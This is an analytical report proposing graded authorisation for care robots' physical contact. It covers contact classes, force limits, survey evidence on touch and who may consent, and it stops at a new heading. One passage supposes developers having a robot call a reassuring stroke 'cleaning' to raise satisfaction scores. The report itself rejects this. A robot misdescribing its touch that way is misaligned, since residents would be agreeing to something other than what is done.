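# Graduated authorisation of physical contact by care and service robots

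## Touch in care work and the robots that provide it

Under graduated authorisation of physical contact, a care or service robot needs different permissions for different kinds of touch. A robot that washes, dresses, lifts or guides people touches them on purpose many times an hour, and what those touches mean to the person varies a good deal. Most people accept a hand under the elbow from almost anyone, but few would let a stranger wash them between the legs. Engineers have worked out how hard a robot may press or strike a human body, but no published standard appears to set out which touches need whose permission. The six contact classes used from here on (routine, body-care, intimate, comfort, emergency, and contact against refusal) are therefore a working illustration with no official standing, drawn from research on touch, consent law, care practice and recent proposals for governing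 robots.

### What care work involves

A carer who gives a bed bath uncovers the body a part at a time, holds and turns each limb, and washes the genitals and buttocks as well as the face and arms. Dressing someone means guiding their hands and feet through openings and pulling cloth over their hips, often while supporting a limb they cannot hold up. To feed someone, the carer brings a spoon or cup to their lips. To lift someone from a bed to a chair, the carer puts both arms around or under them, usually at the back and thighs, and holds them close. In massage, the contact itself is the service. Walking guidance needs only a light hand at the elbow or back, unless the person stumbles and the carer has to grip them.

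Most touch in care work is functional touch, which is needed to carry out a task. The nursing literature calls it instrumental touch. Comfort touch, called affective touch in that literature, is meant to reassure or show affection, as when a carer holds someone's hand. An observer cannot always tell the two apart, since a palm on the shoulder may both keep a person from tipping forward and calm her.

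A planned contact is any touch that the robot's plan includes or predicts, even by parts of its arm that are not doing the task. If the hand washes a shoulder while the forearm rests on the chest, both are planned contacts. Consent is the person's own willingness to be touched in a stated way, and she can withdraw it at any time. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made, so a person may have capacity for a choice about washing but lack it for a choice about surgery the same morning. Authorisation is wider than consent and covers everything that must be in place before a contact may begin, namely the person's consent and any required staff approval or presence. A care plan that lists a daily wash shows that staff have approved the task, but not that the resident is willing today.

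This report uses one invented case throughout. A woman lives in a care home, and a stroke has left her weak on one side. One morning a robot steadies her elbow, washes her arms and then her lower body, dresses her and moves her to a wheelchair. She becomes upset during the morning and later loses her balance. The robot makes all of these contacts with the same pair of hands, but her agreement to the first is poor evidence that she agrees to the rest.

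### Products, pilots and laboratory demonstrations

The robot in this case is well ahead of the market. Most professional service robots do work that doesn't involve touching people. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 sold in 2025 by the suppliers in its sample. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, followed by hospitality and cleaning robots. The federation put sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 and noted that most of their current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

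The contact devices available to care homes and families tend to do one job. A 2019 exhibition listing, the Hong Kong Council of Social Service's *Mobility support robot Hug*, describes a machine that helps a person move from bed to wheelchair or from wheelchair to toilet seat, and supports them while they stand for a while, for example to get dressed. The listing is evidence that the product was for sale, but not of how many people use it.

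Developers showed more single-purpose devices in Seoul in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, an article produced with the help of generative AI, describes a capsule-style shower chair for bedridden patients, a portable feeding unit, a sliding transfer system for small homes, a bed that shifts the patient's posture to prevent pressure sores, and a small mobility robot that supports people on the way to the bathroom. South Korea's National Rehabilitation Center plans to expand its field tests, so these devices seem to be pilots for now. Several touch people without anything like an arm or a hand. The chair or bed surrounds the body, and a carer decides when the person goes into it.

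Hello Robot sells Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, for nearly $30,000, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting it in the home of a man with dementia. According to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, the robot reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, leads him through exercises, and prompts him to wash once he has entered the bathroom. The typical version can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw, but it does not wash or lift anyone. The man washes himself, and for people who can still do so, the question of permission to touch does not arise.

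The Chinese press report *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (凤凰网, 2026) makes bolder claims. It describes humanoid care robots from a Shenzhen company that can supposedly help with toileting, bathing, feeding, transfers, walking and dressing, and adds that care homes and community centres are piloting similar products. It gives no trial results, and a list of functions is weak evidence that a machine performs them safely on frail people. None of the other devices above dresses a person unaided, and none gives a massage.

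Robots have a longer record of lifting people, mostly in laboratories. Research groups have built several large two-armed robots for this, including RI-MAN, RIBA and ROBEAR, with payloads of up to 80 kg. *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on robot-assisted transfers, reports that safety considerations and the machines' large size limit them, and that real care settings do not actively use them. The early humanoids also needed a caregiver's help with key steps, such as lifting the legs.

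### The AIREC transfer

The most advanced demonstration as of late 2026 uses AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), a humanoid on a mobile base with 35 independently moving joints and axes. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) aimed to have it carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair with no caregiver taking part. They chose the task partly because regular transfers help prevent pressure injuries and are among the most physically hazardous things care staff do.

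The team trained the robot's control program entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well. When the program was rewarded for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair, the simulated robot typically threw the human model or lifted it by one thigh or by the head. In one run it carried the model upside down by the ankles. Miller and colleagues then added three kinds of guidance. They rewarded the robot for keeping chosen points on its arms and hands near chosen points on the body, gave the reward for transport only while the robot stayed close, and supplied a rough path for the body to follow. The robot then carried the model in much the same way in every training run.

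The team replayed the resulting motions open-loop on the physical robot, so AIREC did not adjust them to what happened during the lift. It moved a medical training mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair in a replica bedroom, with the chair in two different positions, and nobody intervened. The mannequin was 155 cm tall, weighed 15 kg, and wore jeans and a jumper. The team had loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. The bed and chair had to be placed as they were in the simulation, and the replay ran at a third of the training rate. Some replays of the same motion succeeded and others failed, and Miller and colleagues report no success rate. They believe this is the first such transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid without a caregiver's help. They present it as proof that the learned strategy is physically possible, not as a full test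 of a robot that responds to what it senses.

A human being would be much harder to carry. The team estimates that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, while AIREC's can produce 220. Stronger motors exist, but Miller and colleagues consider safety the more fundamental obstacle, because a typical neural network comes with no guarantee that a slight change in the situation won't cause a dangerous movement. They also say that future versions must have touch sensing over the robot's whole body.

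In the simulations, the designers decided roughly which parts of the robot should stay near which parts of the body, partly for comfort, but training settled the exact hold. In one run the robot's right hand wrapped around the person's left thigh instead of the upper calf, as it did in the other runs. When the team applied random forces to the person's chest to imitate spasms and tremors, training produced a tighter carry, with one hand over her left shoulder and her body closer to the robot's torso. The tighter carry may well be safer, but it is a different touch, and someone who agreed to the looser hold has not obviously agreed to it.

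AIREC's makers intend it to do far more than lift. In *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, project manager Shigeki Sugano describes the goal as a single general-purpose robot for housework, nursing care and treatment. 凤凰网 reports that the target for the next stage is changing a nappy by 2030. Unlike a shower chair, whose contact with the body is limited by its design, a general-purpose robot could go from steadying an elbow to cleaning the groin without any change of equipment, and nothing in the hardware would mark the point at which it needed a new permission.

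### What the physical-safety rules cover

The published standard closest to the resident's robot is ISO 13482, on personal care robots. ISO reviewed and confirmed the first edition in 2020, and it is still current (ISO, 2014). It covers applications in which robots and people touch, and sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and user information. It excludes robots that count as medical devices. According to the standard, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for hazards such as collisions when the edition was published.

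In June 2026 ISO listed the standard's replacement, a second edition that covers service robots in general, as a final draft in the approval phase. The earlier draft that ISO (2024) put to a vote limits its scope primarily to human safety. It drops the old clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting persons, which may leave the resident's move to the wheelchair without specific rules. Its general requirements include clauses on mental stress and on physical contact during human-robot interaction. A clause on protection against unauthorised use appears to concern who may operate the robot, since it is among the rules for command devices. No heading in the general or control-system requirements refers to the consent of the person the robot touches.

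The same draft has an annex that relates the draft's clauses to the essential requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation governs machines as products and what their makers must do before selling them. It does not cover whether a particular resident has agreed to a particular wash.

Engineers looking for numerical limits on contact turn to rules written for factories. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, as the first comprehensive framework for industrial robots that work beside people. It limits force, pressure and speed. Much of it was absorbed into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. But that standard excludes the healthcare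 of a person, service robots open to the public, and the lifting or transporting of people (ISO, 2025), so the best-known contact limits in robotics do not apply to a resident's morning care.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains where the limits come from. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 areas of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it became painful. The specification combines such thresholds with earlier recommendations on acceptable force, and it allows at least twice as much force in impacts lasting under half a second as in longer contact. The 2025 standard keeps these methods unchanged. Thresholds measured in healthy adults may not apply to frail residents. A stroke can also dull feeling on the weak side, so a resident may not notice harmful pressure in time to object.

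To turn a pain threshold into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the tissue is a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy lost by then is stored in the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. If F_max is the largest tolerable force, the highest permissible speed at impact follows:

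v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the upper arm and elbow, which are a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 3 kg. For a robot arm with an assumed effective mass of 10 kg, the specification's formula gives a speed limit of about 0.57 metres per second. If the resident's arm is trapped against a bed rail and cannot recoil, the term for the arm's effective mass (1/m_H) becomes zero and the limit falls to about 0.27 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification does not explicitly model this trapped case, which matters more for someone lying in bed than for a standing factory worker.

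All the quantities in the formula are mechanical. Suppose the resident has agreed only to let the robot steady her elbow and wash her arms. The robot supports her elbow with a force of 20 newtons. When her arms are clean, it moves the cloth down and washes her groin with a force of 10 newtons. The limit for sustained contact is 150 newtons at the elbow and 180 at the pelvis, so the first touch uses about 13 per cent of its limit and the second less than 6 per cent. The second touch is still unauthorised, and a softer cloth or a slower arm would not change that. Many legal systems treat touching without consent as a wrong even when it causes no injury. The table permits more force at the pelvis than at the elbow because it grades the body by sensitivity to pain, whereas a table graded by intimacy would be strictest at the pelvis.

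A contact can also exceed the force limit and still be acceptable to the person touched. A robot arm that supports half the weight of a 50 kg person under her thighs bears about 245 newtons, more than the 220 newtons that the table allows there. The load need not hurt, since the robot's forearm spreads it widely and the tabulated forces assume a contact area of about a square centimetre. A resident who wants to get out of bed might well agree to that lift and still refuse the 10-newton wash.

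## Classifying a planned contact by purpose and intimacy

A resident may accept a lift that applies 245 newtons but refuse a wash that applies 10, because the two touches differ in purpose and intimacy. A robot that identifies the purpose and intimacy of each planned contact before it moves can sort these contacts into a few classes, each with its own permission.

### Two axes and six classes

The first axis is purpose. Besides functional and comfort touch, it includes emergency touch, which prevents imminent serious harm when there is no time to ask.

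The second axis, intimacy, depends mostly on the body area, but also on exposure, clothing and duration. Exposure can make a contact intimate even when the touch itself is not. For example, a gripper that pulls down a waistband may touch only the hip, but it uncovers the buttocks. Clothing reduces intimacy less than exposure increases it. A forearm placed under a clothed buttock during a lift still touches the buttock, and the scheme does not lower the class because of the clothing. Duration distinguishes steadying an elbow for five seconds from holding it for ten minutes.

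The scheme distinguishes three purposes and three levels of intimacy, but it uses all three levels only for functional touch, which it divides into routine, body-care and intimate classes. Comfort touch is a single class because no task depends on it and the robot can always omit it. Emergency touch is also a single class because a robot catching a falling person has little control over where its arm lands. Contact against refusal is a separate class that depends on neither purpose nor intimacy, so wiping a person's arm falls into it as soon as the person pulls the arm away.

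| Class | Purpose | Where and how | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Functional | Brief and light, on the hand, arm, shoulder or upper back | Steadying her elbow; guiding her hand to a rail |
| Body-care | Functional | Outside the intimate areas; bears weight, moves a limb, or washes or dresses her | Washing her arms; drawing a sleeve over her weak hand; lifting her under the thighs |
| Intimate | Functional | Reaches or exposes the genitals, anus, buttocks or breasts | Washing her groin; pulling underwear over her hips |
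| Comfort | Comfort | Any area | Stroking her hand when she is upset |
| Emergency | Emergency | Any area | Catching her round the ribs as she falls |
| Against refusal | Any | Any area, while she objects or resists | Carrying on with the wash after she pushes the cloth away |

The scheme is original to this report, and a care home could reasonably set some of the category boundaries differently. The terms "brief" and "light" in the table need numerical limits before software can use them. One minute and 20 newtons would do as starting values, since they cover a hand under the elbow and a short guided walk, but they are guesses that a home would have to adjust.

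### Which parts of the body people let others touch

The best evidence on body area concerns touch between people. In *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans* (Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues, 2015), 1,368 people in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom coloured in outlines of the front and back of a body to show where they would allow different members of their social circle to touch them. Each outline was labelled with a word for one such person, and the study involved no actual touching. According to the extract in Improbable Research's *Social Touching Maps (taboo or not taboo)* (2015), participants mostly limited strangers to the hands and upper torso, and allowed only the people closest to them to touch the genitals and buttocks.

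According to the same extract, emotional closeness predicted how much of the body one person would let another touch, but how often they met did not. If residents treat a robot as they treat one another, seeing it every morning will make it familiar but will not lead them to let it touch more of their bodies.

*Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching* (Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 386 British participants, taken from the earlier survey, with new ones from 255 people in Japan. Participants in both countries generally let strangers touch only the hands and let partners touch almost anywhere. Emotional bond, the pleasantness of the person's touch, and country together explained about 20 per cent of the variation in how much of the body people let others touch, with country accounting for only 0.4 percentage points. The other 80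 per cent or so reflects differences between individuals and relationships that the survey did not measure, plus noise in the colouring, so an average map is a poor guide to any one resident's preferences.

These maps also don't account for necessary touch, because participants were thinking of everyday situations in which nobody has to be washed. A nurse on her first shift is nearly a stranger to her patients, yet she washes their groins and they usually don't complain. The purpose of the touch, along with the patient's agreement, justifies contact that would be wrong if judged by body area alone.

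### How purpose changes the response

In the clearest experiment on the purpose of touch, a robot made the same movement for everyone and only its words differed. Chen, King and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, had 56 Georgia Tech students aged 18 to 29, most of them studying engineering, lie on a bed in a mock hospital room. A human-sized robot called Cody reached out, lowered a towel-covered paddle onto the bare forearm, wiped about 14 cm each way with an average force of 2.4 newtons, and withdrew. It told half of the participants that it was cleaning them, and the other half that everything would be all right and that they were doing well. Within each half, it spoke to some participants before the touch and to others after it.

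Ten of the 28 people in the comfort groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. The difference held after the team corrected for testing nine outcomes. Participants also rated the cleaning touch as more necessary (4.8 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). These results are the main reason the scheme gives comfort touch its own class, whatever the body area, because many people in the comfort groups would rather have gone without even a light wipe of the forearm, where touch is usually innocuous.

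A weakness of this comparison is that the cleaning script mentioned rubbing the arm, while the comfort script did not mention touch. Some of the ten may have disliked the touch more because it was unexplained than because it was meant to comfort. However, the analysis included only people who could correctly write down why the robot had touched them.

The result on warnings needs the same caution. Chen and colleagues expected people to respond better if the robot spoke first, but participants who heard it beforehand were more aroused and had a stronger preference for not being touched. However, half of these participants had heard only the reassurance, which contained no warning. A few complained that the voice startled them, and the slow reach of the arm may have been warning enough for the rest. Eleven of the 28 people whom the robot touched before speaking said afterwards that they would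 have liked a warning. The experiment is a reason to design the announcement carefully, but it is weak evidence for omitting it.

All 56 participants let the robot wipe their arm a second time, including the 11 who had just said they would rather it hadn't. People tend to comply in laboratories and in care homes, so a resident lying still while the robot works is only weak evidence that she is willing.

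Online viewers also distinguish between the same purposes, and more sharply. For *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (2022), Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo showed videos of a robot with a 24-year-old male patient to 163 people in the United States, whose average age was about 30. In one video the robot took the patient's temperature, and in the other it comforted him about his migraines. About half of the viewers saw versions in which the robot touched him, holding his wrist for ten seconds in the first and patting his arm in the second. On a nine-point scale, they rated the appropriateness of the functional touch at 7.32 and of the comforting pat at 4.50. The viewers did not feel the robot's touch themselves, and what they consider appropriate for a young man with migraines may differ from what a stroke patient would find bearable.

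*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey that covers both purpose and intimacy. The project is about controlling a robot arm that touches a person in several places at once. The 98 participants, aged 32 to 77, were closer to the people care robots are meant for, since 42 were 65 or older and 49 reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home helper and marked which of 37 body regions it could touch for functional help, in an emergency, and out of sympathy. Across all three purposes combined, participants selected arms and hands most often. They tended to choose the upper and lower back for heavier support, and right-handed participants favoured their right arm for lighter help.

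Few respondents chose the buttocks or genitals for any purpose, including emergencies. This is a problem for a scheme that puts all emergency touch in one class. Someone who is falling may well forgive a badly placed arm, but the survey suggests that she would still mind where it touched her. The robot should therefore record the body area of an emergency contact and prefer a less private hold where two would work equally well. The respondents were also only imagining a robot, and Madan and colleagues caution that what people say in advance can differ from how comfortable they are during real contact. Someone who needs help to wash may have to accept touch in a place that she would never choose on a diagram.

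Only one of these studies put older people in physical contact with a robot. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, recruited 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88, 21 of them women. Each walked a ten-metre path with a humanoid called TIAGo Pro, which an experimenter steered by remote control from two metres behind. They walked beside it without contact in one condition, and in the other three they held its wrist, linked arms with it, or rested a forearm on its forearm. The robot offered its arm and asked, and the participant then made contact.

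| Contact | Median force (newtons) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.6 |
| Holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Linking arms | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Forearm resting on forearm | 14.3 | 8.9 |

Linking arms involved the least force of the three contacts but got the worst ratings, so force was again a poor guide to what people wanted. Participants called linking arms uncomfortable and too rigid, and they kept further from the robot than the position required. The result also shows a limit of the scheme, which would put all three contacts in the routine class even though participants clearly did not see them as equivalent. The class determines what kind of permission the robot needs, but permission for one contact does not cover the others in its class, so a resident who agrees to rest her forearm on the robot has not agreed to link arms.

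Leven and colleagues also describe an earlier nursing-home study with a smaller robot, in which four older people could choose whether to touch it while they walked. Only one did. Four people are far too few to generalise from, but ratings from volunteers who must try every condition leave out those who would have declined.

No robot touched anyone's intimate areas in these studies. Madan and colleagues had a robot wipe the arms and legs of eight volunteers without visible mobility limitations, but the purpose was to compare two ways of controlling the robot's arm. The separate comfort class is therefore based on an experiment with students and a set of videos, and the line around the intimate areas is based on surveys and ordinary social norms. None of the robot studies varied exposure, clothing or duration, so the weight the scheme gives these three factors is a judgement.

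### From a motion plan to a class

Once the robot has planned a movement, it can classify the contacts in four steps.

1. List every contact that the plan predicts, with the part of the robot that touches, the place it touches, the force and the time.
2. Find the body area of each contact, and check whether the movement uncovers an intimate area.
3. Read the purpose of each contact from the task.
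4. Assign the class by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first yes. Is she objecting or resisting? Is this an emergency touch? Is it a comfort touch? Does it reach or expose an intimate area? Is it brief, light, and on the hand, arm, shoulder or upper back, without washing, dressing or bearing weight? Any contact still left over counts as body-care.

The first step, listing the contacts, is easy to do badly because engineers tend to focus on the robot's hand. When Madan and colleagues simulated a robot arm wiping a person's limbs in bed, the arm made incidental contact with seven body regions. A list of only the sponge's contacts would have missed most of them.

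For the second step, the robot needs a map of the body with the intimate areas marked. The 37 regions of the PrioriTouch survey would be a reasonable start, although they leave out the fingers and toes, which a carer washes and dries every day.

Chen and colleagues report that nursing researchers define comforting touch as touch that is "not necessary for the completion of a task". For the third step, the robot can therefore delete a contact from the plan and simulate the task again. If the task fails, the contact was functional. If the task still succeeds, the robot should classify the contact as comfort if it was meant to reassure, and otherwise drop it. When the robot's forearm has to rest on a person's chest while its hand washes their far shoulder, the forearm contact has the same purpose as the washing, but its body area is the chest.

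The last question in the fourth step puts any contact that fits none of the definitions in the body-care class. For example, a brief touch on the knee is not routine, because the knee is not on the list, and it does not wash, dress, move or support anyone. Without a default, it would have no class. Because the default is body-care, an oversight in the definitions leads to a stricter class than routine.

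During the resident's morning care, the robot's hand under her elbow is routine contact. Washing her arms with a cloth is body-care, but if the robot's forearm lies on her breast as it reaches across her, the plan also contains an intimate contact. The robot could avoid that by washing the far arm from the other side of the bed. Washing her groin is intimate. Drawing a trouser leg over her foot is body-care, but pulling the waistband over her hips is intimate if it touches or uncovers her buttocks. The class of the move to the wheelchair depends on the hold. In the AIREC simulations, separate training runs produced different grips for the same transfer, and a grip that slips from the thighs to the buttocks changes the class. "Dressing" and "transfer" therefore have no fixed class. The robot has to classify the contacts in the particular motion it has planned, and do so again whenever the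 plan changes.

### When the robot is unsure of the body area

A robot cannot be sure which part of the body it will touch, because camera estimates of where a body lies under a blanket can be wrong and people move. The scheme therefore requires a planned contact to meet the requirements of every class with a probability above 1 per cent. Suppose the robot plans to wash a resident's upper thigh and estimates a 97 per cent chance that the cloth will stay on the thigh and a 3 per cent chance that it will reach the groin. The most likely class is body-care, but the contact also counts as intimate unless the robot replans to bring the chance of reaching the groin down to 1 per cent or less.

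The 1 per cent figure amounts to a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Let *a* be the cost of treating an ordinary contact as intimate, which means a needless request or a wait for staff. Let *b* be the cost of an intimate touch that nobody authorised. If *p* is the probability that the contact is intimate, treating it as intimate is the better choice when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or in other words when

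*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A threshold of 1 per cent implies that *b* is 99 times *a*, so whoever sets it is treating one unauthorised intimate touch as being as bad as 99 needless requests. A resident who thinks such a touch is as bad as 999 needless requests should have a threshold of 0.1 per cent. The engineers can estimate *p*, but they have no special standing to choose the ratio of *b* to *a*.

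A small change of plan is often enough to reclassify a contact from intimate to body-care. If a washing stroke is planned to end 3.8 cm short of the groin, and the robot's error in locating the cloth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the chance of the cloth reaching the groin is about 3 per cent. Ending the stroke 4.7 cm short reduces the chance to just below 1 per cent, which is low enough for the contact to count as body-care. The robot can wash the remaining nine millimetres of thigh during the intimate part of the wash, when it will have the permission it needs.

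Small risks can add up over a wash. If each of 20 strokes has an independent 3 per cent chance of reaching the groin, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. If the errors all have the same cause, such as a wrong estimate of where her hip is, that chance could be as low as 3 per cent. The robot will rarely be able to determine which case applies, so a safer version of the rule applies the 1 per cent limit to the whole task instead of to each stroke.

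All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. A robot that reports a 1 per cent chance of error must be wrong in about one in a hundred such cases, and checking that takes a lot of data. Even if no errors occur, a test needs about 300 contacts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Tests on a mannequin would not establish the error rate for a woman who moves, wears a loose nightdress and has one leg that lies at an unusual angle.

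The rule could also be too cautious. If it classes every contact with a trouser leg as intimate, staff will get so many requests that they start to approve them without looking, and the resident will have to answer the same question repeatedly. A robot whose planned contacts often fall between 1 and 5 per cent needs better sensing or wider margins in its plans.

### Feeding, tooth-brushing and a wash that soothes

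Feeding is an example of the default. A spoon touches the lips lightly and briefly, but the contact is classed as body-care because the face is not one of the routine areas. Chen and colleagues cite observations that lend this some support. Older patients found nurses' touch on the face uncomfortable and were comfortable only with functional touches on the shoulder and arm. The contact remains body-care, but the robot can soften it by stopping the spoon just short of the mouth and letting the person control the last few centimetres by leaning forward, much as the walkers in the 2026 study took the robot's arm themselves.

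Tooth-brushing also counts as body-care under the definitions, because it washes part of the body, but the scheme is probably too lenient about it. Many people would find a robot's brush inside the mouth more invasive than a cloth on the arm. The brush also stops them from saying "stop" clearly, which is the easiest way to refuse. A home that uses the scheme could sensibly apply its requirements for intimate contact to contact inside the mouth, even though the mouth is not on the list of intimate areas.

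A warm wash may both clean and soothe, and such mixtures are common in nursing. Chen and colleagues report that researchers who observed 165 nurse–patient interactions saw functional touch in 78 per cent and comforting touch in 42 per cent. At least a fifth therefore contained both. The deletion test separates the two kinds of touch reasonably well. The strokes that clean her arm are functional, however pleasant she finds them. If the robot notices that she has relaxed and adds another minute of stroking, that extra minute is comfort contact.

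Designers will have a motive to obscure this distinction. People objected much less to the forearm wipe when the robot called it cleaning, so a developer who wants higher satisfaction scores could have the robot describe a reassuring stroke as cleaning too. The classification must therefore use the purpose in the robot's plan, and what the robot says must match that purpose, because otherwise the resident is agreeing to something other than what the robot is doing.

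### Culture, gender and personal history

The average differences between Britain and Japan were small. British participants were more willing to accept touch on the hands, arms and face, while Japanese participants were somewhat more willing to accept it on the feet, legs and buttocks. The order of areas from public to private may therefore vary slightly between countries, and Suvilehto and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to the world's other major cultures. A resident who covers her hair for religious reasons may find a robot uncovering it about as intrusive as another resident would find a robot lifting her nightdress.

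Culture may also affect what people think of the robot itself. *Human–Robot Intimacy* (Bertoni, Klaes and Pilacinski, 2024), a review of research on companion robots, reports that Americans are more comfortable with robots that look less human, and Japanese people with robots that look more human. The American viewers of the care videos don't fit this pattern neatly, because they reported less discomfort when the small humanoid Nao touched the patient than when Hello Robot's Stretch did. This may be because Nao is more like a toy than a person. A class based on body area and purpose leaves out the robot's appearance, which residents may take into account.

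Between people, the toucher's gender affects how much touch is acceptable. Excluding partners, participants in the British and Japanese study allowed women they knew or might meet to touch 18 per cent of the body, and men 12 per cent. The gap was widest among Japanese women. Robots have no sex, but they usually have a voice. Cody's was female, and TIAGo Pro guided its walkers with a male German voice called Klaus. It is unknown whether a male voice makes an intimate wash harder for a woman to accept, and none of these experiments tested it. Letting the resident choose the voice would be very easy.

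A person's history can make a general body map wrong for them. A woman who was once attacked from behind may find a light hand on her upper back very distressing, though the scheme classes it as routine. The body maps left a large share of variation unexplained, which suggests that such exceptions will be common, even if most have less painful causes. The robot should keep a list of exceptions for each resident, which should only move a contact to a stricter class. If a resident says that she doesn't mind contact with her breasts, that is useful information about her consent, but the robot should not reclassify the contact, because she may feel differently next week and because the class also protects her on days when she cannot answer.

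### Whether a language model can judge purpose

Robots increasingly take instructions in ordinary language, and a language model could use the care plan and the planned motion to label each contact as functional, comfort or emergency. This is easy for most contacts. A model that can follow a care plan will classify "wash her legs" as functional touch on the legs. Classification is harder when the words and the motion don't make the purpose clear.

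Cody's movement, for example, had the same force, speed and path in every condition, so no model could have inferred its purpose from the motion alone. Even people who heard the robot explain itself sometimes misread its intention, and Chen and colleagues excluded six of the 63 students they recruited for this reason. A model's input should therefore include the task that the contact came from and whether the contact could be removed from the plan, which a simulator can test.

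The best-known test of a related ability is ASIMOV, a benchmark that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2025. It tests semantic safety, which is the ability of models that direct robots to recognise from the meaning of a situation that an action would be harmful or undesirable. Many of its scenarios derive from hospital records of injuries. Such records are a good source of hazards like scalding water or a blocked airway, but they don't capture unwanted contact that causes no injury, such as washing someone with a soft cloth against their wishes. A high score on these scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish a steadying hand from a pat.

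A more direct test could borrow the design of the forearm experiment. Researchers would hold the motion constant, change the task around it, and compare the model's labels with those of carers and residents. They would report the two kinds of error separately because mislabelling a comfort touch as functional places it in a more lenient class, while the reverse error only leads the robot to ask an extra question. They should also include tasks with misleading wording, such as an instruction to "steady her shoulder" when she is lying flat and does not need steadying.

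Until a model has passed a test of this kind, the robot can still use it in a limited role. Fixed rules would handle the body area and the order of questions, and the model could move a contact to a stricter class but never to a more lenient one. If the model wrongly flags a hand on the shoulder as comforting, the robot asks the resident one unnecessary question. If it fails to flag a comforting pat that the planner has labelled as support, the resident is no worse off than under the fixed rules alone.

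## Setting the authorisation for each class of contact

Once the robot has classified a planned contact, it can look up what is required before it moves. The table gives the minimum for each class. A home or a resident may ask for more for any class.

| Class | The person | How often | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Hears an announcement and does not refuse | Each contact, or each short series such as a walk | Approve the robot's general use with her |
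| Body-care | Says yes to the task | Each time the robot does the task | Enter the task in her care plan; attend if she wants company for touch between collarbone and knee |
| Intimate | Says yes, having had the chance to do it herself | Each occasion, and again before each new area | A named carer approves it that day, stays within call, and attends if she wishes |
| Comfort | Asks for it or accepts an offer | Each time | Nothing, though the care plan may rule it out |
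| Emergency | Nothing, as there is no time to ask | Only while the danger lasts | Come as soon as the robot calls |
| Against refusal | Has refused, so the robot stops | Never on the robot's own decision | Decide what happens next |

A named carer is a member of staff on duty who takes responsibility for the decision and whose name goes on the record. The entries, like the classes, are proposals. Most follow what good practice already expects of human carers, but they are stricter where the robot lacks something a human carer has.

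### What each party can authorise

Only the resident, if she has capacity, can agree to being touched. Her agreement may still not be enough, because she can't be expected to know whether the robot's grip is safe for a shoulder weakened by a stroke. A nurse or carer has to judge that. The professional can approve the task, attach conditions or withdraw the robot, but approval only means that the robot may ask her. Doctors work under the same division between professional judgement and patient consent. *Intimate examinations and chaperones*, published by the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to obtain the patient's consent or "other valid authority" before an intimate examination.

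A relative has much less authority than many families assume. A daughter can tell staff that her mother hates cold hands, and can sit with her during the wash if her mother would like that, but she cannot consent for a mother who has capacity. Professional guidance also distinguishes relatives from chaperones, who are trained members of staff who support the patient and watch what the clinician does. Under NHS England's *Improving chaperoning practice in the NHS*, family members do not replace a chaperone, although a patient may decline one because her relative is all the support she needs. If a resident lacks capacity, a relative's powers depend on local law on proxies.

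The care home chooses the robots, trains the staff and can set stricter limits than those in the table. It cannot treat an admission contract as consent to every future wash, since a resident who signed in March may not be willing one morning in October. This is easy to forget when contact is frequent. The GMC's *Intimate examinations* describes the problem in maternity care, where patients can feel that staff have assumed their consent. The GMC says the same explanation and consent are needed however common the examinations are. A robot that washes dozens of residents a day would create the same temptation to assume consent.

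### Routine and body-care contact

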